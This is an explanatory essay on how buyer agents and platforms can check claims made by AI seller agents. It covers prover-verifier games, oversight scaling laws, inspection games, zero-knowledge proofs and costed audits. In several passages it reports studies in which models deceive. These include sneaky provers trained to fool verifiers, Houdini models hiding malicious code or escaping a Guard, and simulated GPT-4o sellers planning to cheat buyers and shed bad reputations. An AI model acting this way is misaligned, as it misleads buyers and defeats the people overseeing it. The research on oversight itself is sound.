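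Kim and Lee's theorem resembles Kirchner and colleagues'. If the verifier commits first, the game is in equilibrium exactly when the translator always keeps the solver's answer and the verifier is sound and complete. In Kim and Lee's version, completeness applies only to problems the solver gets right, because a good translator can't correct a wrong answer.

In their experiment, the solver got 57.0% of test problems right, and 56.9% were still right after translation. A model trained in a version of the ordinary game got 22.3% right. The translator kept the solver's answer 99.8% of the time. But the models were small and old (Llama-2-7B wrote the solutions and Qwen2-1.5B checked them), and Kim and Lee did not test whether people found the translations easier to check. They also suggest that the ordinary game may have done badly partly because its prover had no room to reason before writing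 its proof.

A merchant could copy this division of labour by using one system to work out which heat pump suits a house and another to explain the calculation to the buyer agent. But Kim and Lee's reward also penalised the translator for convincingly defending the solver's wrong answers. A merchant would be less likely to copy this penalty, because it has no reason to include it when training an agent to sell.

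### How checking fares as the gap grows

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, measured how the capability gap affects the weaker side's chances. They had many pairs of models play four games in which one side, the "Guard", tries to stop the other, the "Houdini", from getting away with something. They rated each model's skill in each role with Elo scores, the system used in chess. If the scores are *E*_G and *E*_H, the Guard's chance of winning is

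1 / (1 + 10^((*E*_H − *E*_G)/400)),

so a Guard rated 400 points lower wins one game in eleven.

They then compared these scores with each model's general rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking based on which models' answers people prefer. Better models were usually better Guards, but how much a Houdini gained from being more capable depended on the game. It gained almost nothing in debate, where the Guard judges two Houdini debaters, but a lot when it had to hide a malicious function in a computer program. Stronger models did better at this because their hidden functions were more likely to work, though they were no harder to detect.

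Engels and colleagues also estimated how well a chain of overseers would do. A trusted model checks a slightly stronger one, which checks a still stronger one, and every check has to succeed. The table shows the estimates for a general gap of 400 points, using the best number of checks for each game.

| Game | The weaker side's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Decide which debater is right | 51.7% |
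| Mafia | Find the one player who is secretly an enemy | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Find a malicious function in a program | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping in a role-played scenario | 9.4% |

The success rates fall further as the gap grows. Debate has by far the highest estimated rate, but it is barely better than chance, because a judge who guesses is right half the time. Guessing almost never wins the other games. The percentages are extrapolated from games between models that were told to deceive, so they shouldn't be applied to shopping. A buyer's service might use such a chain to vet a powerful critic before relying on it, but the estimates are little reason to expect success.

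Later experiments also suggest that a stronger agent's mistakes are harder to catch, even when it isn't trying to deceive. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (*Variation in Verification*, 2025) had 15 models check one another's answers to questions in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. One checker, Qwen2.5-72B, rejected 68% of the wrong mathematical solutions written by Llama-3.1-8B but only 17% of those written by the more capable Qwen3-32B. Weak models contradicted themselves, while strong ones made an early mistake and then reasoned consistently from it. Replacing a small checker with GPT-4o helped little when the solutions came from strong models.

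Checkers often solved the problem themselves and compared answers, so on hard problems they rejected many correct solutions because their own were wrong. Similarly, a buyer's agent may be most likely to reject an honest claim when the claim is complicated.

In *Trust but Verify*, Sedoc, Zhang and Foster (2026) tested newer models without special training. The prover broke its answer into three to five smaller claims. The verifier could accept the answer, reject it or challenge its weakest part, for up to 12 turns. If each challenge independently had a one-in-two chance of exposing a false claim, the claim would survive ten challenges less than one time in a thousand. But the challenges may not be independent, because a verifier that lacks the knowledge to spot a flaw on the first attempt may also miss it on the tenth.

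With Claude Sonnet 4.6 as prover and the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 as verifier, the procedure worked well on graduate-level science questions. The answers that Haiku accepted without change were right 84.2% of the time, compared with 52.2% for the rest. On the much harder questions of Humanity's Last Exam, the accepted answers were right less often than the rest, 15.2% of the time compared with about 22%. Sedoc and colleagues think that Haiku challenged what it half understood and accepted what it couldn't evaluate. A stronger pair, GPT-5.5 checked by Gemini 3.1 Pro, did much better on the same exam, with 59.0% of accepted answers right and 31.0% of the others.

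A verifier can also be strict without reliably telling right answers from wrong ones. When Gemini Flash-Lite checked Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers to the science questions, it declined to accept 43% of them outright, but nine in ten of the answers it declined were right. An operator should therefore test its buyer agent on claims as difficult as those it will face, and examine the claims it declines as well as those it accepts. Sedoc and colleagues also assume that the prover honestly defends its best answer, which a seller agent may not do.

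A persuasive explanation can mislead even a verifier that knows the answer. In *A Plausible Explanation Is Enough to Mislead Multimodal Judges* (2026), 14 AI judges saw wrong answers to questions about images. They rejected 84% of these answers when they saw no explanation, but only 77% when they saw a persuasive one. The same judges were right 93.2% of the time when they answered the questions themselves, so they would have caught at least 93% of the wrong answers if they had worked out their own answer first and rejected any that differed. A buyer agent that has photographs of a sofa should therefore probably use them to decide what colour the sofa is before reading the seller's description.

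### Where the right answers would come from

Nobody seems to have used these methods commercially on any scale. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) finds no documented case of a leading AI laboratory's production systems using methods of this kind, in which weaker systems or people supervise stronger ones. A shopping service that tried them would face two problems that school mathematics doesn't have. One is the information gap, which Kirchner and colleagues' verifier didn't face because it could see the whole problem. The other is that training needs thousands of claims already known to be true or false.

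Commercial records could supply some of these *labels*, as machine-learning researchers call the known answers:

| Record | Claims it can label | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Returns and complaints | Fit, comfort, battery life, "works with your phone" | Faults that buyers never notice, and returns for unrelated reasons |
| Laboratory tests | Materials, contaminants, strength | Differences between the tested sample and the goods sold |
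| Results of running software | Features, file formats, speed | Inputs that nobody tried, and later updates |
| Insurers' and garages' records | Past crashes, repairs, mileage | Damage that nobody reported |

Returns are plentiful but unreliable as training data for a verifier. Suppose a shop sells 1,000 products, and 200 of the listings contain a false claim. Buyers return 100 of those 200 products, plus 100 of the 800 honestly described ones because they changed their minds. A verifier that learned to predict returns perfectly would reject 200 listings, half of them honest, and accept 100 false ones. The shop would do better to train the verifier only on returns where the buyer gave a reason and someone inspected the product.

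A record of purchases leaves out the honest listings that the buyer agent rejected. The agent can therefore learn from this record to avoid accepting false claims, but not to avoid rejecting true ones. Its operator could collect the missing data by buying and testing a random sample of the products the agent rejects, which might be affordable for phone chargers but not for cars.

Some claims leave no usable record of whether they were true. A finished shirt doesn't show whether the factory paid its workers fairly, and a customer whose mechanic replaced a working part won't complain. Sellers don't usually reveal afterwards whether a price was the lowest they would take. For some credence attributes, a laboratory can supply the label that the buyer can't, for example by testing a paint for lead. For others, an audit of the factory may be the nearest thing, and its result is only as reliable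 as the auditor. Kirchner and colleagues expect their method to be less useful where known answers are hard to get. A verifier trained on checkable claims might also judge uncheckable ones well, but they didn't test whether the skill carries over from one field to another.

Software that can be tested by running it is the closest commercial equivalent to school mathematics. *Proof-Carrying Cognition* (2026) argues that only formal proofs, running programs and the rules of games provide labels that are accurate, cheap and impossible to manipulate. Human raters and AI judges can be accurate on ordinary examples, but an agent that trains hard enough against them will find false claims that they accept. Even without manipulation, imprecise scores reduce the benefit of choosing among candidates. In a simulation in the same paper, a verifier whose scores had a correlation of 0.5 with true quality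 chose from 4,096 candidates and achieved only half the improvement that a perfect verifier would have.

The operator could use its records to create the kind of training data that Kirchner and colleagues used, without waiting for real sellers to lie. For cars whose histories it knows, it could have one agent write honest listings and train another to write misleading ones. The buyer agent's ability to detect deception would then depend on the deceptive seller agent it had practised against, which might not resemble the ones it later met.

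### Yesterday's sellers

In theory, committing to a rule first protects the verifier because the rule already accounts for every possible reply. But a trained verifier has seen only some of those replies, and sellers can look for ones that exploit its fixed rule. For example, a merchant can show thousands of draft listings to a popular shopping agent and keep the ones it accepts.

Kirchner and colleagues tested how much protection training offers by freezing their verifiers and training new sneaky provers against them, some with rewards not used in the verifiers' training. From the second round of training onwards, a verifier with a hundredth of the prover's computing power resisted all of these attacks for the full 8,000 training steps. A verifier with a thousandth could still be fooled by some provers several rounds later. More verifier training generally made successful attacks take longer,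 but the researchers could not test a verifier against every possible prover.

They also tried a prover with no assigned role, which was rewarded only for convincing the verifier. A seller agent rewarded only for sales would be in much the same position. In each round, the researchers trained this prover until it had found ways to get high scores with wrong answers and fewer than 20% of its solutions were right. Over several rounds the verifier generally took longer to fool, and larger verifiers became robust sooner. So a buyer agent can learn from sellers rewarded only for sales, as long as someone keeps finding out which of their claims were false.

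Hand-written checks stay reliable longer than learned ones. Zhang and colleagues distinguish methods that limit errors against every possible prover from methods that only do well on average. They describe *self-proving models*, which train a prover to satisfy a fixed, hand-written verifier. The verifier must be sound against every prover, but the prover's success at convincing it is only measured as an average over typical problems. A buyer agent's fixed check might be to search an insurer's database for crashes under the car's registration number. A seller's agent can't change the result of that search with a new style of sales talk. The buyer agent could use what it has learned to decide which claims look suspicious, and use a fixed check, wherever one exists, to decide whether to accept them.

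### What a seller can prove without showing its data

Merchants will often refuse to show their evidence because it includes customers' details, suppliers' names or a secret recipe. A *zero-knowledge proof* is a cryptographic method of convincing someone that a claim is true without revealing anything else. For example, a merchant could prove that the return rate in a fixed set of sales records is 2% without revealing the records.

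*Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (Chiesa, Guan and Yıldız, 2026) lists systems that prove facts about AI models in this way, including that a given language model produced a given output, or that a private model meets a stated standard of fairness. In principle, a merchant could prove that its seller agent was running under particular instructions when it answered a question. This proof would serve the same purpose as the experimenter's guarantee in Erlei's markets that each AI's displayed objective was the real one.

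All these proofs concern computations whose result a computer can work out from the data alone. Some checks also need an answer from outside, such as a laboratory measurement or a doctor's opinion. Chiesa and colleagues prove that no method can handle every check of this kind while keeping the data secret, even if the buyer spends much more time than the original computation took.

In their example, a company wants to sell a drug candidate without revealing the molecule. The problem can be pictured as a table with a row for every possible molecule and a column for every laboratory test. The company claims to know a row with only passes. To confirm an entry, the buyer has to ask the laboratory about that molecule, which requires knowing its structure.

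To guard against false claims, the buyer must ask the laboratory about the secret molecule, which means the molecule is no longer secret. Suppose some method could convince the buyer without that question. A cheat could then choose a molecule at random, invent a series of passing test results for it and follow the honest company's procedure with those results. The buyer would receive the messages an honest company would have sent, and the laboratory's answers about other molecules would not expose the fraud, so the buyer would accept a false claim.

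Adding a critic doesn't solve the problem, because a critic that knows the secret can pass it on to the buyer, and a critic that doesn't know it can't help the buyer do more than a buyer could alone. The proof assumes that test results are random and unpredictable, and it rules out only a method that works for every check. Some particular checks may therefore still be possible without revealing the secret.

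The company can get around the limit if the laboratory signs its results. A *digital signature* is a code that only the laboratory can produce and anyone can verify. The company keeps the signed results private and gives the buyer a zero-knowledge proof that it holds genuine signatures on a full set of passes. The limit no longer applies because checking signatures is an ordinary computation, and the buyer can verify the proof quickly. Chiesa and colleagues show that this works for every check of this kind, under a standard cryptographic assumption. However, everyone has to trust the laboratory, which sees the molecule, to sign only real results and to guard its signing key.

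### Proofs about data and evidence about goods

A proof about a computation shows that someone applied a stated procedure correctly to certain data, but not that the data are true. If the merchant with the 2% return rate had deleted half the returns before locking its records, its proof would still be valid. The inspection tool in BazaarBench could have come with a valid proof that it had calculated each quality score as programmed, and buyers would still have bought vacuum cleaners that didn't exist.

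Evidence about a physical object has to start with someone examining that object. A laboratory's signed test of vitamin pills covers only the pills it received, so a seller can send good pills to the laboratory and cheaper ones to buyers. The buyer is safer if the laboratory picks its own sample from the warehouse, though most pills still go untested. A mechanic can include a car's chassis number in a signed report, and the buyer can compare it with the number on the car that arrives. Software is easier still to check because the product is itself data, so a buyer agent can confirm that the file it received is identical to the one the laboratory tested.

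## When is checking worth its cost?

Mechanics and laboratories charge for their reports, and even a search of an insurer's records may carry a fee. A buyer agent therefore has to decide which checks to pay for. It can compare the cost of each check with the value of the better decision the check makes possible.

### The value of one check

In the car example, a buyer who pays £8,500 without checking gains £1,500 on a sound car and loses £3,500 on a damaged one. With 80% of such cars sound, the average gain is

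0.8 × £1,500 − 0.2 × £3,500 = £500.

A perfect check would let the buyer refuse every damaged car, which would raise the average gain to 0.8 × £1,500 = £1,200. The buyer should therefore pay up to £700 for the check, which is the £3,500 loss multiplied by the 20% chance of suffering it.

Real checks make mistakes. Suppose a check catches 90% of damaged cars and wrongly flags 5% of sound ones. Out of 100 cars, the buyer buys 76 sound ones and two damaged ones, for an average gain of £1,070 per car considered. This check is worth £570 per car. A perfect check would add another £130, £70 from catching the two damaged cars this one missed and £60 from passing the four sound cars it wrongly flagged.

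A check that is too inaccurate to change the buyer's decision is worth nothing, even if it is free. Suppose a check catches only 30% of damaged cars and wrongly flags 20% of sound ones. Out of 20 damaged cars and 80 sound ones, it flags six damaged cars and 16 sound ones, so a flagged car still has a 73% chance of being sound. The buyer should buy any car with at least a 70% chance of being sound, and so should buy this one despite the flag.

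The value also depends on how doubtful the buyer was to begin with:

| Chance that the car is damaged | Best choice without a check | Value of a perfect check |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Buy | £35 |
| 10% | Buy | £350 |
| 20% | Buy | £700 |
| 30% | Either | £1,050 |
| 60% | Refuse | £600 |
| 95% | Refuse | £75 |

A check is worth most at 30%, where the buyer can't decide. Above 30%, the buyer without a check would refuse the car, so the benefit comes from finding sound cars the buyer would have missed. An agent that checks only the listings it is inclined to accept never gets this benefit.

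### Buying evidence in stages

One check changes the value of the next. Suppose a £7 search of insurers' records does as well as the diligent critic described earlier, finding 15 of the 20 damaged cars in every 100 and never flagging a sound one. The search is worth 0.15 × £3,500 = £525. If it finds nothing, the chance of damage falls to about 5.9%, and the value of a perfect inspection by a mechanic falls from £700 to about £206. If the mechanic charges £250, the agent should then stop after the search. Without the records, the inspection would have been worth buying.

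*Paying to Know* (Ventirozos and Shardlow, 2026) proposes a market in which buyer agents buy evidence in this way. Payment systems designed for software now make it practical to charge a fraction of a penny for a single fact. In the paper's example, an agent looking for a reliable used hatchback for under £9,000 pays the seller 25p for a summary of the service history and £1.50 for a fuller set of documents. It then pays other companies small fees to find out whether the car is stolen, written off or still subject to a loan. The agent puts down about £20 towards an independent inspection only if the car passes these checks. An agent buying a replacement engine belt for £15 to £35 would spend only a few pence, mostly on evidence about the supplier's reputation and the belt's materials and origin.

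This is a proposal with invented prices, and nobody has tested whether such a market would work. The agent would buy the most cost-effective fact available and stop when the next one costs more than it is worth. To do this, it needs a good estimate of its own uncertainty, because it will stop too early if it is overconfident and pay for facts it doesn't need if it is underconfident.

Some of the evidence would also come from the seller, so buying it doesn't count as checking unless someone else can vouch for it. A seller might profit from the fees alone. If 200 agents each spent £1.75 on one car's documents, the seller would collect £350 without selling the car. Ventirozos and Shardlow think the record of payments would help sellers, because an agent that has spent £3 to £5 on a car is probably serious about it. But a seller could also use that record to hold out for a higher price, much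 as the seller agents in Alavi and Nozari's experiment could have used the buyer's questions. Ventirozos and Shardlow acknowledge the risks of price discrimination, collusion and sellers withholding bad news, but do not try to solve them.

### How sellers respond to checks

So far, the share of damaged cars on offer has been fixed. In practice, it depends on how often buyers check, because a seller is less likely to lie if a check would expose the lie. Game theorists call this an *inspection game*. The theory grew out of work on arms control in the 1960s and now also covers auditing, according to a survey by Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (*Inspection games*, 2002).

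Suppose the owner of a damaged car can either admit the damage and sell for £5,000, or call the car accident-free and ask for £8,500. Owners of sound cars always call them accident-free. Buyers can pay for a perfect check. If no owner lied, buyers would have no reason to check. But if no buyer checked, every owner of a damaged car would lie, and buyers would then want to check. In the only equilibrium, some owners of damaged cars lie and some buyers check, at rates that leave neither side with anything to gain by changing.

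A buyer has nothing to gain either way when the cost of a check equals the average loss it prevents:

chance of damage × £3,500 = cost of the check.

If a check costs £70, the chance that a car described as accident-free is damaged must be 2%. Of every 100 cars, 80 are sound and 20 are damaged, so about 1.6 of the 20 owners of damaged cars, or 8%, must be lying. Cutting the cost of a check to £7 lowers the chance of damage to 0.2% and the share of these owners who lie to about 0.8%.

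Now let *G* be what an owner gains from an undetected lie, and *F* what the owner loses if a check exposes it, both compared with telling the truth. Let *c* be the share of cars that buyers check. An owner has nothing to gain either way when

(1 − *c*)*G* = *cF*, so that *c* = *G*/(*G* + *F*).

Here *G* is £3,500. If *F* is also £3,500, buyers check half the cars. If *F* is £31,500, they check a tenth. If a liar loses nothing, buyers have to check every car.

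The penalty thus affects how much buyers check, but not how many owners lie. *Finite Population Dynamics Resolve the Central Paradox of the Inspection Game* (2025) explains that each side's rate of lying or checking depends entirely on the other side's payoffs. A higher penalty makes lying less attractive, so buyers can check less until lying is as attractive as before. The paper uses evolutionary models of finite populations to resolve this paradox. In a real market, a higher penalty might well reduce lying for some time before buyers start checking less.

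The paradox also depends on who receives the penalty. *Applications of Inspection Games* (Avenhaus, 2004) analyses ticket inspections on Munich's public transport, where the operator keeps the fines. Inspectors should check a share of passengers equal to the fare divided by the fine, and the share who travel without a ticket equals the cost of a check divided by the fine. With a €3 fare, a €60 fine and checks costing €1.50, inspectors would check 5% of passengers, and 2.5% would travel without a ticket. A higher fine reduces both shares here, because it makes catching someone more profitable. Similarly, if a car buyer received £3,500 for exposing a lie, a £70 check would be worth buying at a 1% chance of damage, and only about 4% of owners of damaged cars would lie.

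In the model, the fines exactly cover the cost of the inspections. Munich's inspectors checked about as often as the formula recommends, but in 1997 the city treasurer complained that the inspectors brought in only about half of what they cost. Avenhaus suggests that regular fare dodgers recognised the inspectors and avoided them. Sellers could also avoid checks by a buyer agent with predictable habits. If it never checks cars under £3,000, for example, dishonest sellers will price their cars just below that.

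### When the balance keeps shifting

*AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (Agarwal, Lin and colleagues, 2026) applies the inspection game to a pair of AI models. One model, the solver, answers questions and may be rewarded for a convincing wrong answer. The other, the auditor, decides whether to incur the cost of having an answer examined. The equilibrium has the same form as the one for cars, with an added cost for false alarms. Larger penalties for the solver again lead to fewer audits.

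Agarwal and colleagues also found that the equilibrium is generally unstable. Models learn gradually, so they don't settle at the right rates. The researchers therefore added a program that keeps adjusting both models' rewards based on how they behave. In tests with a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, the program cut false answers on programming problems by as much as 52%.

A shopping service could go through a similar cycle. Suppose its buyer agent finds few false claims for several months, so the operator reduces the checks to save money. Sellers gradually discover that lying is profitable, complaints increase, and the operator restores the checks. The checks may be keeping the rate of false claims low, so a low rate alone is not a good reason to stop them.

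Imperfect checks also need a minimum penalty to deter lying. If a check catches 90% of lies, one lie in ten still succeeds even when buyers check every car. Lying then pays unless a caught seller loses at least £389, a ninth of the £3,500 gain. *LLM eBay* (2026) illustrates this with a simulated market in which providers sell specialised language models and describe each model's writing style. With no safeguards, the average error in these descriptions was 0.424. Checking the models' output reduced it to 0.147 when the price was fixed, and to 0.015 when the payment depended on how accurate the description was.

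### Promising to check

An individual buyer has no reason to check when every seller is honest, so some sellers still lie in the inspection game. A buyer who could make a binding promise to check would do better. If *G* and *F* are both £3,500, a promise to check slightly more than half of all "accident-free" cars makes lying unprofitable. All of these cars are then sound, and the buyer gains £1,500 on each. At £70 per check, checking costs about £35 per car, which leaves an average gain of about £1,465. Without the promise, 2% of these cars are damaged and the average gain is £1,400.

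Avenhaus finds a similar advantage in arms control, where an inspector's tests sometimes raise false alarms. The state sometimes cheats if it and the inspector choose their strategies at the same time. But the inspector can induce the state to comply by always inspecting and credibly announcing in advance how sensitive its test will be.

Robert Townsend worked out which reports should be checked under a binding agreement between two people. In *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification* (Townsend, 1979), one person's income varies, and nobody else can observe it without paying for an audit. The two agree beforehand how much one will pay the other and when there will be an audit. For example, an investor might finance a firm whose profits only its owner can see.

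If audits can't be random, the best agreement looks like an ordinary loan. The firm owes a fixed sum, and the lender audits it only when it reports profits too low to pay in full. A firm with good profits gains nothing by exaggerating them, so its report needs no audit. Insurance with a deductible works similarly, because the insurer investigates only losses that exceed the deductible.

A buyer's agent should spend money checking the claims that would make the buyer pay more. A claim that a car is accident-free needs a check because it raises the price. If the seller admits that the car has been in a crash, the agent can usually believe it, because the admission lowers the price. A claim that hardly affects the price or the buyer's decision, such as one about the brand of the floor mats, needs no check even if it is probably false.

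Townsend also showed that random audits can be better still. Suppose the investor audits every report of low profits, and this makes lying clearly worse for the firm than telling the truth. The investor can then skip a few of these audits at random without making lying worthwhile, and both sides can share the saving. Townsend called this a major criticism of his own non-random scheme. If lies can be punished severely enough, very rare audits may be enough to deter them.

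These agreements work only if the checker carries out the checks it promised. Once the threat of checks has made every seller honest, each check only confirms what the buyer agent already expected, so an agent that decides case by case whether a check is worthwhile will skip it. An operator could prevent this by having ordinary software choose claims at random and requiring the agent to check them. Sellers would also have to know about this rule for it to deter them.

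### Who should pay for the checks

Each buyer gains when other buyers check, so each would prefer that others pay for the checks. In the inspection game where a check costs £70, a buyer who never checks gains £1,400 on average, the same as one who always checks, because the other buyers' checks keep most sellers honest.

*On the Impossibility of Informationally Efficient Markets* (Grossman and Stiglitz, 1980) analyses this problem in financial markets. Traders can pay to learn something about what an asset will return. Those who learn good news buy, which raises the price, and other traders can then infer the news from the price without paying. The more traders pay for information, the less each of them gains from it. If prices revealed everything the informed traders knew, nobody would pay. But then prices would contain no information, and a trader could profit by paying for it. The market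 can therefore reach equilibrium only if prices reveal just part of what informed traders know, so that they still gain from paying for it.

Buyers of goods learn from each other more through reviews and sellers' behaviour than through prices, but they have the same reason to leave checking to others. How much careless buyers benefit from others' checking depends on the market. Armstrong (2015), in *Search and Ripoff Externalities*, distinguishes markets where well-informed consumers improve the deals available to everyone from markets where the less informed pay for everyone's generous deals. In the second kind, a hotel might offer cheap rooms because some guests don't notice the price of breakfast. If a buyer agent checks only for its own owner, a seller that can recognise such agents might be honest with them and keep misleading everyone else.

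A check that is too expensive for one buyer can be worth paying for when many people buy the same product and share the cost. Suppose 1,000 people are each about to buy a charger, there is a 5% chance that its safety claim is false, and a false claim would cost each of them £15. A perfect laboratory test is worth 75p to each buyer, or £750 to all of them. If the test costs £400, the group should pay for it, but no buyer should pay for it alone. Buyers of different used cars can't share an inspection because each car needs its own, but ten agents considering the same car might each pay £7 for the same search.

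| Who checks | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Each buyer's agent | It can choose the checks that matter to its owner, who bears the loss from a false claim | It repeats other agents' work, or leaves the work to them |
| A shared consumer body | It pays once for many buyers and can commit to random checks | People may use its results without contributing |
| The platform | It can check each listing before anyone sees it, and can remove sellers | It earns money when people buy |

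A shared body seems best for checking mass-produced goods, if it can keep enough paying members. A platform is better placed to check one-off items such as used cars, since it already handles every listing. But it will tend to run the checks that increase sales.

### A platform that checks before it publishes

The delivery company DoorDash already uses AI to verify product details. *TRACE* (Kumar, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes the company's system, which has filled in missing details for 31 million product entries. One agent collects evidence from the seller's catalogue, commercial product databases, photographs and the web, and proposes a value, such as a battery's type. It must confirm that a web page describes exactly the same product, including the size and the number in the pack. A second agent then judges whether the evidence supports the value.

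In a sample of groceries and alcohol that people reviewed, 98.2% of the first agent's values were correct. An early version of the judge could only pass or fail a value. People confirmed 98.4% of the values it passed, but it also failed many correct ones, which made up 88% of its disagreements with the human reviewers. Kumar and colleagues therefore gave it two more options, "unverified" for a plausible value that it can't confirm and "uncertain" for conflicting evidence. DoorDash sends uncertain values to a person but publishes unverified ones if the first agent was confident enough. This avoids discarding good information, but a shopper or buyer agent can't treat every published value as confirmed.

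DoorDash's system also doesn't usually test the seller's honesty. It gives the seller's catalogue priority and uses the web to fill gaps, not to correct the seller. If the catalogue directly supports a value, the judge passes it without searching further. So if a seller falsely lists biscuits as gluten-free, the system may turn this into a neat, searchable label and make the false claim more convincing.

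In a five-week experiment, showing shoppers the extra details increased completed purchases by 0.48% and reduced missing or incorrect items by 1.08%. The experiment tested the whole system, so we can't tell how much the judge contributed. Accurate details helped sales here, so both DoorDash and its customers benefited. A platform would have less incentive to run a check that removed popular but misleading listings.

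### When the seller pays for proof

A seller can also pay for evidence and offer it to buyers. Xie (2026), in *When Pricing Agents Meet Buying Agents*, models a sale in which a seller's agent estimates what a product is worth to a particular buyer and sets a personal price. The buyer's agent makes its own estimate and may doubt either the seller's estimate or the seller's promise to set prices by a certain rule. Each doubt calls for different evidence. *Signal evidence* proves what the seller's agent learned about the product's value, and *execution evidence* proves that the price came from the promised rule.

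Suppose the seller promises to leave the buyer 20% of the product's value, and the buyer's agent must insist on 20%. The seller's agent estimates the value at £10,000 and asks for £8,000. The buyer's agent estimates it at £9,000 and will pay at most £7,200. The sale fails although both agents are following the same rule. Execution evidence would prove that the seller kept its promise, but the price would still be too high for the buyer's agent. Signal evidence might help by persuading the buyer's agent to raise its estimate.

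Xie shows that the buyer's agent should pay for signal evidence only if it might change the decision and its average benefit exceeds its cost, the same rule as for the check on the car. If the seller's agent always charges a different price when it has different information, the price already reveals that information, so signal evidence is worthless. Execution evidence could still be valuable, because an honest rule and a broken promise might produce the same price.

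Execution evidence can also make a buyer less defensive. In one of Xie's numerical examples, a product is worth either 1 or 3. Without the evidence, the buyer programs its agent to demand at least 25% of the value, and the seller lets its agent charge whatever earns most. With it, the seller commits to a more restrained price and the buyer demands only 5%. The seller's average payoff rises from 0.85 to 1.10, so the seller would pay up to about 0.24 for the evidence.

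A seller may provide too little evidence because it ignores what buyers save on their own checks, or too much if the evidence mainly justifies a higher price. For example, a dealer might pay to prove that a car is a rare model even if the buyer would have bought it for less without the proof. These results come from a mathematical model, and Xie has not tested them on real agents.

### What automated checks cost

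*Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde, 2026) describes an automated audit that checks a shopping assistant's statements against a shop's records. An AI customer tries to buy certain items from a simulated shop with 10,000 products, and the assistant searches, answers questions and fills the cart. After the conversation, a language model lists the assistant's factual claims. Software checks claims about prices, stock and the assistant's own actions against the records, and an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4.5, checks product descriptions against the catalogue.

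The audit covered eight assistants, each with 160 conversations:

| Kind of claim | Compared with | Error rates of the eight assistants |
|---|---|---|
| Actions, such as "I've added it to your cart" | The log of the assistant's actions | 5.0% to 15.8% |
| Prices, stock and totals | The catalogue and the cart | 1.1% to 4.5% |
| Product features | The catalogue entry | 5.0% to 25.2% |

Checking each kind of claim separately revealed faults that an overall score would have hidden. Two assistants, GPT-OSS 20B and Qwen3 30B, invented product features about four times as often as the others, but their claims about prices were no worse than usual. In one conversation, GPT-OSS described liquorice twists as "slightly crunchy" when the catalogue listed them as chewy. The customer chose another product and ended up with exactly the right cart, so a test of the final purchase alone would have missed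 the error.

The claim check typically cost $17.79 for 160 conversations, or about 11 cents each. If 5% of conversations contained a false claim that the check would catch, the check would pay for itself once the average loss from such a claim exceeded about $2.20. At that rate, it is worthwhile for most purchases of more than a few dollars. The 11 cents excludes the cost of collecting the records, which the simulation already had.

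Older estimates for a different task are similar. *A Modular LLM Framework for Explainable Price Outlier Detection* (2026) puts the cost of auditing 1,000 products for unusual prices at $105.30 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Doing it by hand would cost $3,333, assuming a person earns $10 an hour and audits three products an hour. But on one of the paper's measures, only 54% of the prices the model flagged were real outliers. If someone has to review each flagged price, the saving will be smaller.

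A more expensive model doesn't necessarily give better value. When Kumar and colleagues replaced the evidence-gathering agent's model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, with the newer Gemini 3.5 Flash, the cost rose sevenfold and the share of requested details that the judge accepted fell from 85.5% to 81.9%. However, the judge was still Gemini 2.5 Flash, which may have been more likely to accept work from the same model.

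The audit by Shah and Sáez de Ocáriz Borde has a similar weakness, because nobody has compared its judge's verdicts with those of people. When GPT-5.4 judged conversations by two of the assistants, it was stricter about false claims than the audit's judge. The audit also assumes the catalogue is accurate. It can catch a seller agent that contradicts the merchant's records, but if the merchant has listed a crashed car as accident-free, the seller agent can repeat the lie and pass. To check the merchant as well, a buyer agent needs records that the merchant doesn't control.

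Cheap software doesn't create those records. In the inspection game, only about one in 9,000 owners of damaged cars would lie if a perfect check of any car cost 10p. But in the earlier example, insurers had no record of five of the 20 damaged cars. If the owners of those five know this, they can lie without fear of a records search, however cheap it is. A car that passes the search would still have a 5.9% chance of being damaged, and it would be worth paying a mechanic up to £206 to look at it.

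## What makes a seller lose by lying?

In the inspection game, an owner caught lying lost an amount *F*, but the model did not specify the source of that loss. It can come from bad ratings, money the seller has staked on the claim, a penalty from the marketplace, or the law.

| | Who detects the lie | What the seller loses | What a cheated buyer gets | Evidence needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ratings | Buyers, after using the product | Later sales | Nothing | Only the buyer's opinion |
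| Staked claims | A buyer who challenges the claim | The stake | The stake, less a fee | Enough to convince whoever rules on the challenge |
| Marketplace penalties | The marketplace, from complaints | Its rating, and so later sales | Usually nothing | More complaints than normal |
| Consumer law | Regulators, and people who sue | Fines or compensation | Sometimes compensation | Proof of what the seller claimed and that it was misleading |

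### Bad ratings

Ratings deter only sellers who expect to make more sales. Suppose a car dealer earns £500 on an honest sale and gains an extra £3,500 by calling a damaged car accident-free. Honesty earns the dealer more only if the lie would lose them more than seven later sales. Someone selling their only car has no later sales to lose.

Negative feedback about eBay sellers rose 44% before they left the site, according to research by Luís Cabral and Ali Hortaçsu cited in *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets* (Lei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026). To see whether AI sellers behave similarly, Lei and colleagues built a simulated market, TruthMarketTwin, in which ten sellers and ten buyers, all run on OpenAI's GPT-4o, traded for ten rounds. In a version with only ratings, the researchers asked each seller every round what it would do in various situations.

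Every seller answered that it would switch to low-quality goods if the current round were the last. In 63% of answers, sellers with a bad record chose to abandon it and start again under a new identity, and they actually did so about 11 times per run. In 43%, sellers planned to exploit the opening rounds, when buyers had no ratings to consult. The questions offered only two options, one of them plainly exploitative, so the answers are weaker evidence than the sellers' actions. But both show the same weakness in ratings, which are tied to a name that an online seller can change.

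### Staking money on a claim

A *truth warrant* is money that a seller stakes on a claim and forfeits if a challenge shows the claim is false. An honest seller gets it back. Because the stake is tied to the claim instead of the seller's name, a new seller can use one straight away, and a dishonest seller can't escape the loss by changing its name.

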